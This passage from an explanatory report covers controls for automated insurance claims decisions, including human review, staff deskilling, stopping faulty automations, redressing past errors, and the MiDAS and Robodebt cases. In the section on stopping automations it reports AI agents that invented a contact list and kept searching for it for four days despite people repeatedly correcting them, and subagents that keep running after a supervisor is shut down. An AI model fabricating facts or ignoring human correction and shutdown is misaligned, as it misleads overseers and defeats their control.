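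The gap between 85% and 44% is therefore a poor measure of what human review adds. The 44% figure is more useful as a warning that investigators who inherit a bad rule can leave thousands of wrong findings uncorrected.

According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the agency's director stopped automatic decisions after employees told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. By then, MiDAS had been running for 22 months. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice was not followed.

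According to the 2020 opinion, a contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too punitive. Staff may sometimes have been slow or too lenient, but some of their reluctance was probably good judgement, given how many findings the agency later reversed.

Michigan then restored human decisions, and by May 2017 the agency said that only trained staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. A legal settlement had already included the new practices, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). The dispute continued, and in January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) describes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance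 Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

### Whether staff lose their skill

An organisation can restore human review only if its staff can still do the work. Most of the direct evidence on whether AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so the result is a concern even for experts.

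The study can't show that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and it didn't report how long its doctors spent looking. Zhou also worries that the two groups of patients differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but that would have raised the detection rate. Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

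*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but their results afterwards weren't significantly different from their results before.

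Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

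These studies probably understate the risk for an insurer. All the doctors kept doing colonoscopies, but a claims handler may go a year without deciding a payment if the automation's payments go out without review. The insurer can check cheaply for a decline by giving its handlers 50 past claims twice a year, without the automation's answers, and comparing their accuracy over time. Fifty claims would reveal only a large decline in any one person, but a team's combined results would be more precise.

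### When removing review makes sense

Removing review gets money to customers faster. If a storm doubles the number of payments for two weeks and the reviewers were already fully occupied, they fall two weeks behind. An automation can process the extra payments immediately. It may also be more consistent than adjusters, who often disagree about the same case, but if a rule is faulty, it will repeat the error in every case where the rule applies.

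Many reviewers also add little. If the invented insurer's reviewers caught only 20% of wrong payments, it would spend $384,000 a year to prevent $51,200 of errors. Inattentive reviewers are also unlikely to deter fraudsters or consider unusual cases properly.

A low catch rate can be a reason to improve review instead of removing it. Improving review makes sense for refusals, but checking every payment would cost more than it saved even if reviewers caught every error. The consequences of an error therefore matter more to this decision than how well reviewers currently perform.

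The main argument against removing human review is that harm can continue for a long time before anyone acts. Michigan's claimants faced penalties and seized wages, and many didn't learn they had been accused until it was too late to appeal. A fraud finding at an insurer could also do lasting harm, even when the claim is small. A person should decide from the evidence whether there was fraud, with the authority to reject both the software's answer and the rule behind it.

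Payments are a better candidate because most mistakes are small and the insurer can correct an underpayment later. There are also enough payments for a sample to be informative while costing far less than full review. Full review makes sense for an automation that makes only a few payments a month, because sampling offers no such saving. It also makes sense for a new product, where the handlers themselves are still working out what the policy covers.

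The insurer should also consider how easily it could reverse the decision. If other staff handle similar claims every day, it can restore review within days. If only the payment reviewers understood the work, it should keep them for at least six months after straight-through processing begins, perhaps reviewing refusals. Six months of samples would contain 600 payments, enough to detect a large rise in errors before the reviewers leave. Keeping them would cost more than dismissing them on the first day, but much less than hiring and training six replacements during a failure.

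## Stopping a faulty automation and correcting its past decisions

Suppose the owner of the invented insurer's household claims automation investigates an alarm and finds a fault. Stopping the automation protects the next customer, but it doesn't help people who have already lost money. The insurer needs a written procedure for both, because the owner will be following it in a hurry:

1. Stop or restrict the automation the same day. If only refusals are affected, removing its permission to refuse may be enough. If nobody knows the cause, the owner stops everything.
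2. Use the register to find automations that rely on its output or share its model, and warn their owners.
3. Move waiting cases to people, with the most urgent first.
4. Copy the logs, instructions and reference documents, and suspend automatic deletion.
5. Find the cause and reproduce the fault on a copy.
6. Identify every affected customer, back to the first faulty decision.
7. Correct the decisions and pay what the insurer owes, with interest.
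8. Notify the regulator where the law requires it. A lawyer should check this on the first day, because some deadlines are short. Under the GDPR, a firm normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach, such as letters sent to the wrong customers.
9. Restart only when the automation passes its old test cases and new ones based on the fault, and someone outside the claims department approves. People then review every decision for a while, as they did when the automation was new.

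The insurer has to copy the records before any repair, because it may lose its only copy of the faulty instructions if the builder corrects them first.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends giving human reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools, undo actions that haven't yet taken effect and force a return to manual work. At the insurer, the owner, the deputy and the head of the central AI team should each be able to stop the automation alone. A mistaken stop takes up some hours of handlers' time, while the faulty instruction about gradual leaks causes the automation to wrongly refuse about five customers every working day.

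### How stopping one step can cause new errors

Suppose the insurer switches off its fraud model, and the next step in the automation treats the missing score as zero. The automation then pays forged claims that it would otherwise have sent to an investigator.

Stopping the claims mailbox sorter could be just as harmful. Customers' replies would pile up unread while another automation kept closing claims after 14 days without a reply, so it would refuse customers who had answered on time. When restarted, the sorter may also process emails that handlers dealt with during the stop and pay those claims twice.

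Each automation should hold a case when an expected input is missing. Stopping an automation should also freeze any deadline whose expiry would harm the customer.

Agents that delegate work are harder to stop. Reid and colleagues warn that when someone shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it started may keep running. They recommend passing the shutdown signal on to those agents and giving each a time limit in case the signal fails.

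Wrong output can also keep causing errors after the automation that produced it is stopped. Reid and colleagues describe four AI agents organising an event together. One invented a contact list of 93 people, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Similarly, a wrong summary in a claim file could mislead other automations long after the insurer has stopped the summariser, so staff need to find and mark the copies.

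### Rehearsing a stop

Telukunta and colleagues recommend drills in which staff deliberately cause faults to check that safeguards work, a practice software engineers call chaos engineering. Reid and colleagues suggest testing what happens when an agent is unavailable, responds late or returns corrupted output.

The invented insurer could test these faults on a copy of the household automation, using made-up claims. Twice a year, it could also stop the live version for a quiet morning. Staff would then handle about 80 claims themselves, which would take about 20 hours of work at 15 minutes each. They would record how long the automation took to stop, whether any payments still went out and whether every claim reached a person.

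A rehearsal may reveal that the only employee who can stop the automation is on holiday, that the handlers' logins have expired, or that an overnight payment run still sends out everything approved before the stop. These problems are easy to fix in advance, but any of them could add a day to a real emergency.

### Whether enough people can take the work back

The automation decides 40,000 claims a year, or 160 per working day. At 15 minutes each, they take at least 40 hours of work a day, or five people working eight hours each, as the table shows.

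| Work that people take over | People needed |
|---|---|
| Decisions at 15 minutes each, eight hours a day | 5 |
| The same, with six productive hours a day | 7 |
| The same, with 30 minutes for each refusal | 8 |
| Whole claims from start to finish, at 1,000 per handler a year | 40 |

The number of handlers the insurer needs depends mainly on which step has failed. A handler can decide a claim in 15 minutes if software has already read the documents and looked up the policy. If the software can't read the documents reliably, the handler has to read them too, and the insurer may need closer to 40 people than eight.

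The insurer already has about three people reviewing refusals, so it needs to borrow at least five more. If it finds only one, the four can do half the work, and the backlog grows by about 80 claims a day, leaving about 800 customers waiting after two weeks. The insurer should decide beforehand which customers to put first, such as those who can't live in their homes, and which outside claims firm could help.

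A fallback plan that works when one automation stops may fail when several stop together. If 30 automations share a model and all stop at once, the same eight people may be named as the fallback for many of them. The central AI team should add up the staff needed to cover each group of automations that could fail at the same time.

### Looking back at past payments

A look-back is a re-examination of past decisions after someone finds a fault. Suppose the share of payments that are wrong rises from 2% to 5%, and the insurer stops the automation three months later. That delay is realistic, because the running total described earlier takes 2.6 months on average to detect such a rise. In those three months the automation makes 8,000 payments, and about 400 are wrong, compared with 160 at the old rate.

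Finding the cause first is cheaper and more thorough than rechecking all 8,000 payments. A full recheck would cost $96,000 at $12 per payment, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors would still miss 160. If the 240 extra errors all come from one invoice layout that the automation misread, the insurer can recheck just those payments for about $2,900, and the handlers will know what to look for. The insurer should then check a random 300 of the other payments. About six errors would be normal, but 15 would suggest a second fault.

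The review of past decisions has to go back to when the fault began, which may be well before the alarm. In this case, the insurer can find that date by searching for the first invoice with the new layout. If the cause leaves no such trace, handlers can sample earlier and earlier weeks until they reach one with a normal error rate.

Customers who were paid too little should get the difference with interest. Overpayments are harder to correct, because the mistake was the insurer's and an honest customer may have spent the money. Writing off a typical $400 overpayment is often cheaper than collecting it, and it avoids demanding money based on records that have just proved unreliable.

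### Reopening refusals before anyone complains

In three months, the faulty instruction about gradual leaks produces about 300 wrong refusals before any human review. If 10% of those customers appeal, 270 don't. At $900 per claim, an insurer that waited for complaints would keep $243,000 that it owed. Each customer sees only one letter with a plausible reason, so the insurer can't expect customers to find the fault.

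The insurer should therefore reopen every refusal made for that reason, including those a person approved, because reviewers often miss misapplied rules. Under the FCA's guidance on complaints, UK firms that find a systemic problem should consider redress for customers who haven't complained.

Correcting the payment may not undo all the harm. The refusal may have raised the customer's renewal premium or entered the training data for the next fraud model, so the insurer has to correct those too. A customer who borrowed to repair her floor may also be owed the interest on the loan.

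### What the insurer must have recorded

None of this is possible unless the insurer saved the right records when it made each decision.

| Record | What the insurer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including the policy data as it stood that day | Decide the claim again |
| Versions of the model, instructions, rules and reference documents | List every decision the faulty version made |
| Output, including intermediate results such as the invoice amount | Find the step that failed |
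| The reviewer's action and its time | See whether a person examined the case and changed the result |
| The reason given to the customer | Find everyone refused for that reason, and withdraw it in the new letter |

The insurer needs to save the original output as well as the inputs and version numbers, because it can't rerun old claims on a model once the supplier retires it.

Keeping these records conflicts with limits on storing personal data. Under the GDPR, firms may keep such data only as long as they need it for its purpose, and a claim file can contain medical details and photographs of someone's home. A fault may stay hidden for years, so firms have a reason to keep old files, but the possibility of a look-back could justify keeping everything forever.

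A reasonable compromise is to keep full files for as long as a customer could bring a legal claim, and let only a few people open them. After that, the insurer could keep only version numbers, reasons and outcomes that no longer identify anyone. If it finds a fault, it can suspend deletion for only the affected cases. Reid and colleagues also describe agents that handle placeholders while separate software inserts the real data. They propose this to prevent leaks, but it would also keep many personal details out of the logs.

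### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Like Michigan's MiDAS, the scheme followed fixed rules and wasn't an AI automation.

The government had compared benefit records with tax records for years, but before Robodebt, staff checked the differences. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt removed that check, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It sent people letters telling them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed their annual income, the system spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

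The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other six. Averaging her income over the year puts A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the system flags A$13,000 as undeclared income.

Many people had little chance of correcting this. To push people online, officials left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the reviews went back about five years. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected most of the others to receive debts based on averaging.

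Warnings came early. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. After the department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, the press reported debts that were plainly wrong, and the main body representing welfare charities wrote to the minister.

The department paused the online system in January 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It worked on practical problems but kept the averaging. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law, and the system resumed. The Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another official had misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal in 2015.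 It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. The scheme ran for almost three more years, despite many tribunal rulings against averaging. According to the judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The public inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

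### Repaying the money

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$112 million to cover interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

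The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen when they settled. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs.

TRT World puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion. This figure apparently includes debts the government cancelled before collecting them, because the debts it claimed and the two settlements add up to about that much.

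People from whom the government collected too much can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss, or ask for an individual assessment. The fixed payments should arrive by March 2027 and the individual ones should begin in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, so some people will have waited more than a decade.

Compensating people for Robodebt also required changes to the law. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that the payments could otherwise have been taxed or counted as income, which could have reduced people's benefits.

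### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It said the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commission's criticism of outside bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, for failing to hinder the scheme.

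The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. They include giving people a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, letting independent experts examine the rules and listening to frontline staff. It also recommended that the agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it.

### What applies to a private insurer

One recommendation was for officials to identify tribunal rulings with wider legal significance and bring them to senior staff. An insurer should do the same with appeals. If a customer wins because a rule is wrong and the insurer corrects only her claim, the other customers refused under that rule remain refused.

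The 2017 pause also shows how an insurer could stop an automation, improve its letters and website, and restart it with the faulty rule unchanged. This is much less likely if the builder has to reproduce the fault and show that it is gone.

Only about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is at most 29% of those who received unlawful debts. An insurer that knows whom it wrongly refused should therefore send them the money without asking them to apply. It could reserve individual assessment for people with further losses.

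Some of Robodebt's harm came from powers that a private insurer doesn't have, such as taking money from people's benefits and tax refunds. But an insurer's mistakes may be harder to notice. People who received demands for thousands of dollars complained to journalists and politicians, while someone whose $900 claim is refused may assume the insurer is right.

Drift alarms wouldn't have detected Robodebt's main fault, because income averaging was wrong from the first day and the system applied it as designed. An insurer that discovers a rule that was wrong from the start has to reopen every case the rule affected, not just the recent ones.
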